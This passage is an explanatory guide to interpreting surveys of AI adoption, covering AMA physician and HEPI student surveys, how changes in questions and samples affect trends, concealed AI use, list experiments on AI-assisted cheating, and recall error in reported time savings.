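| Unfinished questionnaires | Excluded | Excluded | Included if sufficiently complete |

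Counting only named use changes the trend as well as the level. The survey rounds took place in August 2023, autumn 2024 and January to early February 2026, so the two intervals were of similar length. Growth slows from 28 percentage points to 15 in the published series, but speeds up from 10 points to 24 when only named use is counted. Henry's article reports a 78% increase between 2023 and 2024, although a rise from 38% to 66% is an increase of 74%. Named use grew by 26% over the same period.

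The AMA added the "uncertain" option in 2024 and counted everyone who chose it as a user. In 2023, doctors who did not know what their practice offered had to guess or choose "none of the above", and many of them probably chose the latter. The published series therefore compares a 2023 figure without the uncertain doctors to later figures that include them.

Offering the option was still a good idea. Some of the uncertain doctors may well use AI inside their records software, so the figures for named use could be too low. If all the other answers are correct, the share of responding doctors with at least one listed use was between 48% and 66% in 2024, and between 72% and 81% in 2026. The smallest change these ranges allow is a rise from 66% to 72%.

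### Longer lists and unfinished questionnaires

The AMA added two uses to its list in 2026: clinical chatbots for patients and virtual patient simulations for training. A doctor whose only AI use was a training simulation would have counted as a non-user in 2024 but as a user in 2026. If people answer the other items as before, a longer list can raise the share who tick at least one item but cannot lower it.

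The simplest way round this problem is to compare individual tasks that were on the list in every round.

| Use in practice | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
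| Draft replies to patients' messages | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

All seven rose in both intervals, and most rose faster in the second. This is strong evidence that the longer list doesn't fully explain the growth in named use. Research summaries went from one of the less common uses to the most common, while help with diagnosis grew much more slowly.

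The AMA also reports that the average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026, and presents this as physicians adopting a broader range of applications. But the average includes non-users, who count as zero. Dividing it by the share of physicians who named a use (38% in 2023 and 72% in 2026) gives 2.9 uses per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026. Most of the increase therefore came from more doctors using AI. Users had only slightly more uses on average, and the 2026 survey gave them a longer list to choose from.

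The AMA's handling of unfinished questionnaires also makes the years harder to compare. In 2023 and 2024 the AMA analysed only physicians who completed the survey, but in 2026 it also included partial responses that it considered sufficient. Of the 1,692 physicians who took part in 2026, only 1,342 answered the question about use, so the 72% figure leaves out 350 people, or 21% of participants.

The worst-case bounds for non-response can be applied here too. About 966 physicians named a use. If none of the 350 had a listed use, the share among all participants would be 966/1,692, or 57%. If all of them did, it would be 1,316/1,692, or 78%. Doctors with little interest in AI may have been more likely to give up, which would make 72% too high. Even the lower bound of 57% is well above the 48% for 2024, though the 2024 figure also leaves out anyone who started the survey and gave up.

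The AMA warns that its changes to the questionnaire "limit strict comparability across all survey waves". It adds that differences between years may partly reflect doctors' growing ability to recognise AI in their tools. If a records system has drafted replies since 2024 but a doctor only realised in 2026 that AI was writing them, measured use rises in 2026 even though the doctor's practice hasn't changed.

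Chance is a much smaller concern. For two independent random samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For named use in 2024 and 2026, this gives 3.7 points, compared with a rise of 24 points. The surveys therefore firmly support a large increase in reported use between 2023 and 2026, at least among the kinds of doctors who answer them. The best summary is that named use almost doubled over that period, from 38% to 72%.

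### From 53% to 94% of UK undergraduates

Stephenson and Armstrong wrote the 2026 edition of the student survey published by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. The share of undergraduates who said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work was 53% in the 2024 edition, 88% in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The central question hardly changed between editions, although several other things did. Each time, students saw a list of ways to use generative AI when preparing assessed work and marked everything they had "ever done".

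| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Sample | 1,250 undergraduates, through the university admissions service UCAS | 1,041 full-time undergraduates, through the research company Savanta | 1,054 full-time undergraduates, through Savanta |
| Weighting | Age, sex, country, ethnic group and similar | Gender, institution type, year of study and similar | As in 2025 |
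| Definition of generative AI | Tools that generate text | Tools that generate text, images and other content | As in 2025 |
| Uses listed | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Used for assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| 95% margin of error | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

HEPI gives a margin of error of about 3 points for every edition, which is right for shares near 50%. The margins in the table are calculated from each year's result. For 2026, the calculation is 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/1,054) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. These margins assume random samples and ignore weighting, which usually makes estimates less precise. Ipsos allowed for weighting in its teacher survey, which raised the margin from 4.2 to 5.0 points.

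The rise from 53% to 88% is 35 points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The change of polling channel could account for some of it, because students on a commercial online panel may be more comfortable with technology than those who answered through UCAS. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) also lists a new option, using AI to structure one's thoughts, which 39% of students chose. But use also grew for tasks listed in both surveys. The share who asked AI to explain concepts rose from 36% to 58%, and the share who used it to summarise articles roughly doubled. The longer list cannot easily explain those increases, so most of the rise is probably real.

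The next rise, from 88% to 94%, is much less certain. The 6-point difference exceeds its margin of 2.4, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Stephenson and Armstrong added two options in 2026, searching the internet with AI and generating visual or audio material, and 36% of students chose the first. Most of the older options barely changed. Explaining concepts went from 58% to 61%, summarising from 47% to 49%, and suggesting research ideas stayed at 40%. If a few per cent of students used AI for their assessed work only to search the internet, the new option would account for much of the increase. Stephenson and Armstrong also give the 2025 figure as 89% instead of 88%, a difference that matters little for the earlier 35-point rise but is a sixth of this one. They advise caution in comparing the years because each edition added options.

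The recall period also changed in the broader question about AI use for any purpose. The first edition asked about use "since beginning your studies", which meant two or three months for a new student and more than two years for a final-year student. Freeman noted that 19-year-olds reported relatively little use and thought this was probably because they had been at university only a short time. Later editions asked about the current academic year. The shorter period should lower the result for older students, while the longer list of uses should raise it. The published totals don't show how far these effects cancelled out.

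### When nearly everyone says yes

Once 94% of students are counted as AI users, the figure can rise by at most 6 points, however much students' habits change. Differences between groups are also hard to see. Two equally large groups can differ by at most 12 points, with 100% in one and 88% in the other. Both groups could also be at 94% even if one used AI every day and the other twice a year.

Comparisons between users and non-users also become very weak, because six per cent of 1,054 students is only 63 people. If half of them had some characteristic, the margin of error for that share would be 12 percentage points. The 63 may also be unusual in ways unrelated to AI, such as taking a course without written assignments.

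Overall AI use can rise while a particular kind of use falls. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of UK students who used AI for any purpose rose from 92% to 95%, but the share who used it to generate text fell from 64% to 56%. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that students may have moved to more specialised tools, but say the reason is unclear.

Surveys measure AI use better when they record how often people use it, for which tasks and how much they rely on it. Ipsos asked teachers on how many days in a school week, from 0 to 5, they used AI. The answers show how many teachers used it weekly, how many used it daily and the average number of days, which was 1.3 for preparation and administration. Among UK students in 2026, 18% used AI daily to find and understand traditional sources such as textbooks and lecture notes, and another 53% did so weekly.

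Reported use of AI for single tasks still has room to rise. The share of students who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work went from 3% to 8% and then to 12%. The last increase, of 4 points, exceeds its margin of error of 2.6 points, and a university planning its assessments can learn more from it than from the rise to 94%.

Reliance is harder to measure, but the 2026 edition includes a useful attempt. Students chose the description that best fitted how they worked:

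| Typical way of working | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Mostly traditional sources, rarely generative AI | 13% |
| Both, but traditional sources more | 21% |
| An equal balance | 29% |
| Both, but AI more | 29% |
| Mostly generative AI, rarely traditional sources | 8% |

Almost everyone in this table is an AI user by the broadest definition. But the first and last groups study in very different ways, and a researcher interested in learning would want to compare them.

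### Net change and the people behind it

The AMA and HEPI surveys are repeated cross-sections, so, like the two rounds of the GP survey, they show net change but not who changed. If *g* is the share of the whole group that started using AI between two rounds and *s* is the share that stopped, then

change in prevalence = g − s

Named use among physicians rose from 48% in 2024 to 72%. If the same doctors made up the profession in both years, the smallest change that fits these results is that 24% of them started and nobody stopped. The largest is that all 52% without named use in 2024 started and 28% stopped, which would be more than half of the 2024 users. The results also fit everything in between.

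A question about whether someone has "ever" used AI cannot show whether they have stopped. A student who tried a chatbot for one essay, disliked it and never used it again would still count as a user in every later survey. If the same people are surveyed each time, and they remember and answer correctly, the share who have ever used AI can only rise or stay level.

However, the student population changes between surveys. Most students who were in their final year in late 2023 had left by the 2026 edition. Stephenson and Armstrong report that the proportion of students who had already used AI at school rose from 44% to 51% in a single year. Some of the growth in university use may therefore have come from new students who already used AI when they arrived. A panel survey could separate them from students who took up AI during their degrees.

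### Checks before comparing two years

The AMA and HEPI publish enough detail for a reader to make most of these checks:

1. **Population and channel.** Both rounds should cover the same kind of people and reach them in the same way. When RAND returned to teachers' AI use in spring 2024, it drew on a different one of its surveys from the earlier round.
2. **Mix of respondents.** Practice owners were 26% of the AMA's respondents in 2024 and 23% in 2026. A shift of 3 points in the mix can change the overall result by at most 3 points, so it cannot explain a rise of 24.
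3. **Definition and wording.** The full question matters, including its examples. Notes under charts often give changes away. Below its chart of business AI use, the Federal Reserve (2026) explains the Census Bureau's new wording.
4. **Recall period and season.** "Ever", "this academic year" and "in the last two weeks" measure different things. A survey in the first weeks of term may also miss use that begins when assignments are due.
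5. **Answer options.** In HEPI's 2024 edition, 9% of students said that assessment had changed "significantly" because of AI, and others could choose "a little" or "don't know". A year later, 59% agreed that it had changed "a lot". The second question offered a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so the 50-point gap is a poor measure of what universities did in between.
6. **The base.** Percentages of all respondents, of users and of those who finished the questionnaire are not interchangeable.
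7. **The headline sum.** Readers should rebuild the total from the separate answers and see where "uncertain" and "don't know" ended up.
8. **Size of the change.** It should exceed the margin for a difference between two samples, and also any plausible effect of the changes in method. Items that stayed the same in both rounds help to judge this.

Survey organisations can make some results more comparable between years using data they already have. The AMA could recalculate its 2026 result using only the original 15 uses and completed questionnaires, which would remove two of the differences from 2024. HEPI could count only the six original uses in all three editions.

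Changing a question's wording takes more preparation. The safest method is to give the old question to a random half of the sample and the new one to the other half for one round. If the old wording gives 50% and the new one 60%, the 10-point difference estimates the effect of the wording, and researchers can compare the 50% with results from earlier years. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error for that difference would be 4.3 points.

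## Judging whether people admit to using AI

Even a survey that draws its sample well and asks the same question each time will give a wrong result if people don't answer truthfully. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make you look good to others. In surveys about AI, it mostly leads users to say they don't use it, but it can also lead non-users to say they do where managers or colleagues admire the technology.

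### Who has a reason to hide AI use

Students can have a lot to lose by admitting that they used AI. At Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam, students who cheat fail the subject the first time and face expulsion the second, whether or not they used AI (Nguyen and Goto, 2024, *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*). The rules are often less clear elsewhere. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas says that some of his colleagues want students to use AI while others threaten harsh consequences. He thinks students conclude from these mixed messages that AI use is shameful. Denying it is then the safe answer, even for a student who only asked a chatbot to explain a lecture.

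For clinicians, the sensitive part is often which tool they used or what data they gave it. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* covers 388 students at the Université Grenoble Alpes in France and includes questions about how they handled patient-related information. An honest answer could mean admitting a breach of confidentiality. Many trainees also don't know whether a tool is allowed, so they can't tell whether it is safe to admit using it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, which had only 49 respondents, 92% were unaware or unsure of their medical school's AI policy, and 94% were unaware or unsure of the policy where they practised.

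In Bagla and colleagues' survey of 70 hospitalists, two-thirds reported using AI. Clinicians had to log in to answer questions about tools their hospital had not endorsed, so anyone who feared being identified had a reason to deny using AI. Such denials would make the two-thirds figure too low, whereas the researchers suspected that non-response had made it too high, and nobody knows which bias was larger.

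Anonymity can make respondents less afraid of being punished for admitting they use AI. For *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, an earlier survey of UK GPs, the survey platform removed e-mail addresses and other personal data before passing the answers to the researchers. Anonymity can do less about embarrassment, since some people prefer not to admit things even to themselves.

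People who hide their AI use from a teacher or colleague may still admit it to a researcher. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers told interviewers that they kept quiet about AI around colleagues who might judge them, even when they believed that many others used it. Similarly, 112 of the 180 users of language models in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) reported having used one secretly. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) measures whether students intend to hide their AI use from instructors and others, but a high score would not prove that a student also lies in anonymous questionnaires.

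People can also overstate their AI use where it is admired. Imas expects this when their employer encourages AI use and they feel they ought to use it more. A company that asks its staff whether they use a chatbot it has bought for them may well overestimate use. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a lecturer who was unwilling to tell enthusiastic colleagues about a failed attempt to use AI, because they would not listen to criticism of the technology.

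### Asking about other people's use

Researchers use indirect questioning to study a sensitive behaviour without asking people to admit to it, for example by asking about their peers. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI themselves, and about 90% said the average student did.

According to a University of Chicago article on the study, the two numbers should be close because every respondent belongs to the same population as their peers. If people are honest about others and know what they do, the true figure is near 90% and a third of users hid their use (30 of every 90). If people are honest about themselves, the true figure is 60% and they overestimate everyone else's use. Both explanations could be partly right. For example, if the true figure is 75%, one user in five hid their use.

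The yes-or-no version of the question could also produce the 30-point gap even if all respondents told the truth and judged their peers correctly. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that the average student used AI, which is different from guessing on average that 90% of students did. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student is a user, so an informed respondent should say yes.

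This problem does not affect the answers about frequency. Imas reports that students most often put their own use at zero to one day a week, while their median estimate for other students was four to five days. Even allowing for errors in reporting frequency, a difference that large suggests that students conceal their own use, overestimate other students' use, or both.

To find out which, the researchers described the gap to a separate online sample of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most cited shame or the fear of seeming lazy or incompetent. This is useful evidence that AI use carries a stigma, but the students were guessing at other people's motives and knew no more about the true figure than anyone else. One gave the opposite explanation, that a few heavy users lead others to assume that most students use AI.

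Research offers some support for that view, since students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs or have casual sex, as The Hechinger Report notes. AI use is similarly easy to notice, because people talk about it and leave it open on their screens. Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT on laptops when he walks through his class, but he could be overestimating for the same reason.

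Other surveys limit how common concealment can be. If a third of users denied using AI in every survey, and no non-users claimed to use it, direct questions could never produce a figure above 67%. Yet *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that over 80% of students at Middlebury College, a selective US college, reported using AI academically. In the UK, 94% of undergraduates now report using it for assessed work, so at most 6% of respondents can be hiding such use. The UK survey lists mostly respectable uses, such as explaining concepts, which probably makes it easier to say yes.

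The Chicago result is therefore good evidence that self-reports and peer reports disagree, but weaker evidence that 90% is the true figure. Potasznik and Haehn (2026), in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, use the same two questions at the University of Massachusetts Boston and call the difference between the answers an "underreporting index". That name is accurate only if none of the gap comes from misjudging peers.

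### How a list experiment works

A list experiment also hides individual answers, but it asks people only about themselves. Nguyen and Goto used one with 1,386 students at Thai Nguyen University in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release.

1. The researchers wrote four harmless statements, for example that the student had once received a top mark or intended to take a summer course.
2. They divided the students into groups at random. The control group of 457 saw only the four statements. A treatment group of 467 saw the same four and a fifth, which said that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT.
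3. Each student reported how many statements they agreed with, without saying which ones.
4. The researchers subtracted the control group's average from the treatment group's.

prevalence = mean count in treatment group − mean count in control group

The average answer was 2.058 in the treatment group and 1.821 in the control group, a difference of 0.237, so an estimated 23.7% of students cheated. The harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages because students were assigned to the groups at random. The extra statement in the treatment group adds one to the answer of each student who cheated and nothing to anyone else's, so the difference in averages is the share who cheated. An individual answer of "3" does not show whether that student cheated.

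Three assumptions have to hold. The first is random assignment, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' age, sex and other characteristics.

The second assumption is that people count the sensitive statement truthfully. This is difficult for a student to whom the four harmless statements and the sensitive one all apply, because the truthful answer, "5", reveals that the sensitive one does. Nguyen and Goto therefore included one statement that most students would accept and another that most would reject. Fewer than 9% of answers were at either extreme.

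The third assumption is that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others. A student who sees the word "cheated" may become wary and give a low number regardless of the truth, which would make the estimate too low. Nguyen and Goto ran a statistical test for such effects and found none. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to AI models instead of people, warns that respondents may give higher counts simply because the list is longer. If this added 0.1 to the average count among human respondents, the estimate would be 10 percentage points too high. Researchers can prevent this by giving the control group an extra statement that is false for everyone, so that both lists are the same length.

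### The cost in precision

A list experiment gives up a lot of precision in return for privacy. The harmless statements vary from person to person, and all of that variation ends up in the estimate. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, which is close to what Nguyen and Goto found, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124

A list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If 10% of the same people say yes to a direct question, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 2 points. A list experiment would need about 22,000 people in each group to match that.

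The direct question gives a more precise estimate than the list experiment, but concealment may bias it. At this sample size, the list experiment's typical error from chance is about 6 points, so it can be expected to get closer to the truth only if concealment biases the direct answer by more than that. A bias that large is plausible for cheating, but probably not for a question such as whether a student has ever asked a chatbot to explain something. A list experiment among the 70 hospitalists, with 35 in each group, would have had a margin of error of 47 points.

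A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people by having everyone answer two different lists. Half the sample sees the sensitive statement in the first list and half in the second, so each person is in the control group for one list and the treatment group for the other. Sehgal and colleagues used this design to ask 1,996 people on Prolific about AI help in completing studies, and asked another 504 directly. If answers to each list had a standard deviation of 1, a single list would give a margin of error of 8.8 points, and averaging two unrelated lists would reduce it to 6.2. The statement covered any study at any time and did not mention whether the use broke the rules, so it measures a broader behaviour than cheating.

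Randomised response is another way of hiding individual answers. Suppose each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 55% say yes, 50 points come from the coin and the other 5 from the half who answered truthfully, so the prevalence is 10%. With 1,000 people, the margin of error on that estimate is 6.2 points. Imas notes that such methods protect people from outside sanctions but work less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves. This is probably also true of list experiments.

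Survey questions about cheating can be worded more gently without losing precision. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) surveyed a class of about 120 online master's students at Georgia Tech. It asked how often they had cheated with AI tools, which is easier to answer honestly than whether they had. It also asked whether they knew someone who had cheated. That question may put people at ease, but it measures prevalence poorly, because 119 students could all answer yes about the same person. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) relies mainly on practical questions to 214 university teachers, on the grounds that a question like "Is AI necessary?" invites cautious answers where university policy is unsettled.

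### Two list experiments on cheating

Nguyen and Goto also asked the control group directly whether they had used ChatGPT to cheat, and 9.6% said yes. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools* (Newton, 2025) used a comparable method in August 2024 with UK undergraduates in their second year or above, recruited through Prolific. Its results look very similar to Nguyen and Goto's.

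| | Nguyen and Goto, Vietnam, May 2023 | Newton, UK, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted cheating when asked directly | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Estimate from the list experiment | 23.7% | 21.9% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 10% to 37% | 9% to 35% |
| Gap between the two methods | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 0.3 to 27.7 points | 0.2 to 25.9 points |

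Each gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce, and the estimates are so imprecise that their close agreement is partly luck. When Nguyen and Goto adjusted for students' characteristics and differences between schools, their list estimate fell to 20.4%, and the gap was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. But combining the two studies gives stronger evidence than either alone. The combined gap is about 13 points, plus or minus 9, which makes it fairly likely that direct questions understate how many students do things they would call cheating.

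Nguyen and Goto also gave a third group a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The list experiment put this at 21.6%, while 22.5% of the control group admitted it when asked directly. Students who hide past cheating out of shame might be expected to hide their plans as well, but the direct figure was no lower. Perhaps they feared punishment for something they had already done but not for an intention. The result also gives some reassurance that the length of the lists didn't inflate the estimates. If students tended to count higher on longer lists, the list estimate for intentions should have been above the direct one.

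List experiments quickly become unreliable as groups get smaller. The Vietnamese experiment put cheating at 30.1% among newly enrolled men, 40.1 points higher than among newly enrolled women, which implies an estimate of −10% for the women. Nguyen and Goto reasonably describe this as no proof of cheating, but a negative share is impossible, and that is also a reason not to read much into their comparisons by sex and year of study.

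In Newton's study, the direct question had a third option, "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", which 9.4% chose. The list had no such option, so students who were unsure had to decide whether to count the statement. Adding the unsure students to the 8.9% who admitted cheating gives 18.3%, within 4 percentage points of the list estimate. Most of the gap could therefore come from uncertainty about what counts as cheating rather than from deliberate concealment.

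The students' descriptions of what they did make this quite plausible. One had a chatbot turn research notes into first drafts and called it cheating, while another had it write an essay plan and said that wasn't cheating. Although 85% agreed that they knew their university's rules, students clearly differed on what counted as cheating.

Newton's checks also show how easily people misread a list. One attention check asked participants how many of several statements were true for them. The only true statement was "I am a living human being", so the correct answer was 1. In the pilot, many people answered 5, apparently because that statement was fifth in the list. Before the main survey, Newton reworded the instructions and added an example. Another check listed five invented AI tools and asked participants which ones they had used, to catch people who tick boxes without reading. Students aged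 20 or under were underrepresented, making up only 24% of the sample compared with 52% of the student population.

### The survey of 95,000 US students

The largest study of undergraduates' AI use appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues analysed answers collected in spring 2024 from more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Chirikov told Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley that the team asked about cheating indirectly, so that students would feel freer to tell the truth. Indirect methods are less precise, but this sample is large enough to compensate. A list experiment like the one above would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points if the sample were split into two equal groups.

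About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least monthly. An estimated 9% or more of the students who used AI cheated with it. Since non-users can't have cheated with AI, this is about 6% of all students (two-thirds of 9%). PulseAugur's *Study: 9% of college students cheat using AI tools* wrongly applies the 9% to all students in its title, though its text gives the right group.

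Six per cent is far below the 22% and 24% from the two list experiments, and below the lower ends of their confidence intervals. The wording of the question is a likely reason. According to *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026), by the biology education researchers Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, the question asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work in class, knowing that it might not be allowed. A student who had a chatbot explain the answers to a problem sheet could count that as cheating in Newton's survey but truthfully answer no to this question.

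Chan and Brownell object to the comparison between disciplines on similar grounds. Only 5% of biology students reported this kind of cheating, a much lower share than in fields such as computer science and business. But large biology courses rely heavily on questions with one correct answer, and a student who gets a chatbot to pick the right option hasn't obviously submitted AI-generated content. Students who write essays or code have much more opportunity to do what the survey question describes. The ranking of disciplines may therefore reflect how they assess students rather than how honest the students are.

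This is a strong objection to the ranking, although nobody has shown how biology students understood the question. Researchers could test it by asking separately about multiple-choice questions, written work and code, and for each type comparing only students who had such assignments. The objection is weaker against the finding that 26% of daily users cheated, compared with 7% of monthly users, unless daily users are more likely to study subjects with a lot of writing or coding.

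Students who are inclined to cheat may simply use AI more, so Chirikov does not claim that frequent use leads to cheating. Daily users also have many more chances to break a rule at least once. If monthly users worked with AI on 9 days in an academic year and 7% of them cheated, then at the same risk per day, about 80% of people who used it on 200 days would cheat at least once. The share among daily users was 26%, so they may well cheat less often per day of use than monthly users do.

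Chan and Brownell also object that the data were two years old at publication. Chatbots began to handle images and audio well in May 2024, and better reasoning models followed in September, which made many more assignments vulnerable. They want researchers to put the date of data collection in the title or abstract. Chirikov agrees that the data are old, saying the survey feels as if it is "from a past life already". Chirikov also calls the cheating figure conservative because it counts only students who recognised that their use was not allowed.

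More recent figures support this. Henricksen and Gallagher (2026), in *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*, found in spring 2026 that 84% of students at one US university used generative AI at least weekly. The *Science* study is still a useful record of early 2024, but a university shouldn't use its 9% to estimate how much cheating it has now.

### How false answers change the percentage

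Two numbers describe how well a question separates users from non-users. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of users who say that they use AI. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of non-users who say that they don't. If *P* is the true prevalence,

observed prevalence = Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P)

On the first reading of the Chicago survey, the true prevalence *P* is 0.9, two-thirds of users admit to using AI and no non-users claim to use it, so the observed prevalence is 0.667 × 0.9, or 60%. In a company that promotes AI, 95% of users might admit it and 20% of non-users might falsely claim to use it. If 40% of staff really use AI, a survey would show 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 50%.

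Rearranging the formula gives the true prevalence:

P = (observed prevalence + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Surveys rarely measure what share of AI users admit to using it (*Se*) or what share of non-users say they don't (*Sp*), but a reader can still try plausible values. If all non-users tell the truth, between 80% and 100% of users do, and 60% of respondents report using AI, then between 60% and 75% of respondents use it.

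### How hidden users shrink comparisons

Concealed AI use causes larger errors when researchers compare users with non-users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students use AI and 70% of them pass an exam, while 80% of the 100 non-users pass. The true gap is 10 points. If 300 of the users deny using AI, and their pass rate is also 70%, the survey counts 400 non-users with a pass rate of 72.5%, and the measured gap falls to 2.5 points.

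| | Students | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they use AI | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Say they don't, but do | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Say they don't, and don't | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All who say they don't | 400 | 290 | 72.5% |

The researcher sees a gap of only 2.5 points, a quarter of the true one, because three-quarters of the apparent non-users are really users. As long as nobody falsely claims to use AI and concealment is unrelated to the outcome,

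observed gap = true gap × share of apparent non-users who really are non-users

The loss depends heavily on how common AI use is. In each row below, a third of users hide it.

| True prevalence | Observed prevalence | What remains of a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 9.6 points |
| 30% | 20% | 8.8 points |
| 60% | 40% | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 60% | 2.5 points |

When few people used AI, those who hid their use barely affected comparisons between users and non-users, because they were a small part of the large group counted as non-users. Now that most students use AI, the same rate of concealment can make a real difference between the groups almost disappear. A survey that finds no difference may therefore provide little evidence about whether one exists.

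Lying distorts comparisons involving cheating less, even though students have more reason to lie about it. If Newton's list estimate is right, only about 40% of students who cheated admitted it when asked directly. But most students don't cheat, so about 86% of those who denied it were telling the truth, and a comparison between students who admitted cheating and those who denied it would show 86% of the true difference.

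Scaling up an observed gap to correct for unadmitted AI use is risky because the result depends on the true rate of use. When 60% of students admit to using AI, an observed gap of 2.5 points implies a true gap of 10 points if 90% actually use it, but only 6.7 points if 85% do. The Chicago survey can't show which of these rates is right.

The formula also fails if concealment is related to the outcome. Suppose that AI has no effect and that 80% of both users and non-users pass. Students who failed may be more reluctant to admit relying on a chatbot. If 90 of the 180 users who failed and 210 of the 720 who passed hide their use, the pass rate is 85% among admitted users and 72.5% among apparent non-users. The survey would show a 12.5-point advantage for AI users even though AI has no effect. A list experiment can't correct these pass rates, because it doesn't identify which students hid their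 use.

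## Judging reports of how much people use AI and how much time it saves

People with no reason to hide their AI use can still be wrong about how much they used it. Recall error is the difference between what people did and what they honestly remember doing. It is less of a problem for yes-or-no questions, since most people know whether they have used a chatbot this year. People find it much harder to say how many hours a week they use one, or how many minutes it saves them, because hardly anyone keeps count. Researchers usually check for recall error by comparing answers with a usage log, which the software records automatically.

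### How honest answers go wrong

When asked how often they used AI in the past month, most people think of a typical day and multiply rather than recalling each occasion. This works for steady habits but poorly for AI use that comes in bursts, such as a student's use before a deadline. People also misremember when events happened, so they may count something from six weeks ago as part of the past month.

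Short uses are probably the easiest to forget. When Sehgal and colleagues asked people on Prolific directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there, 11% said yes, and the list experiment gave 14%. But the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users showed that 68% had done so at least once. Part of the gap arises because the survey also covered lighter users. About 63% of its respondents used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like the 408 and no other respondent had used AI on a study, the true share would still be 0.63 × 0.68, or 43%.

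Concealment is unlikely to explain most of the rest, because the list experiment protected people who did not want to admit using AI. Forgetting is more plausible, because the 408 people had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each and used AI in only 1% of them. In 40% of those cases, the help was a single exchange with ChatGPT.

The 68% may also be too high, because small errors can inflate a count of people who have ever used AI, in a log as well as in a survey. A language model decided which exchanges counted as help. If it wrongly found help in one study in 1,000, the 1% would barely change, but someone who had completed 1,750 studies without any help would have an over 80% chance of being counted as a user.

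People also seem to underestimate how often they will use AI for small tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people predicted they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, while the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions of the tasks, the prediction was 20% and the actual rate was 38%. The study measured forecasts rather than memories, but people who don't think of themselves as using AI for small tasks may also leave those uses out of a survey answer.

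Rounding can substantially distort estimates of time saved. If an AI scribe saves a doctor 1.5 minutes on each of nine appointments a day, the true saving is about 68 minutes in a five-day week. A doctor who rounds the saving per appointment to 2 minutes will report 90 minutes a week, and one who rounds it to 5 will report almost four hours. Answer options can also hide savings. If a survey records time spent in whole hours per week, a true saving of 20 minutes a week moves only about a third of people to a lower option, and the others appear to have saved nothing.

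If some people guess too high and others too low, the average may still be right even though individual answers are inaccurate. Comparing averages can therefore miss errors that show up only when researchers compare each person's answer with their log. If everyone errs in the same direction, the average is wrong too, and a larger sample does not help.

### Perceived and logged time at one medical centre

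Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, made that person-by-person comparison at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They studied 310 physicians who started using an ambient AI scribe in outpatient clinics between December 2024 and February 2025. The records system logged how long each physician actively spent reading, writing and editing notes. The researchers compared the average for the 12 weeks before adoption with a later 12-week average. They left out the first four weeks with the scribe, when physicians were getting used to it.

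About 90 days after adoption, the physicians received a survey about how the scribe affected their documentation time. Of the 252 who answered, 32.5% said it decreased that time significantly and 54.0% said somewhat, so 86.5% perceived a saving.

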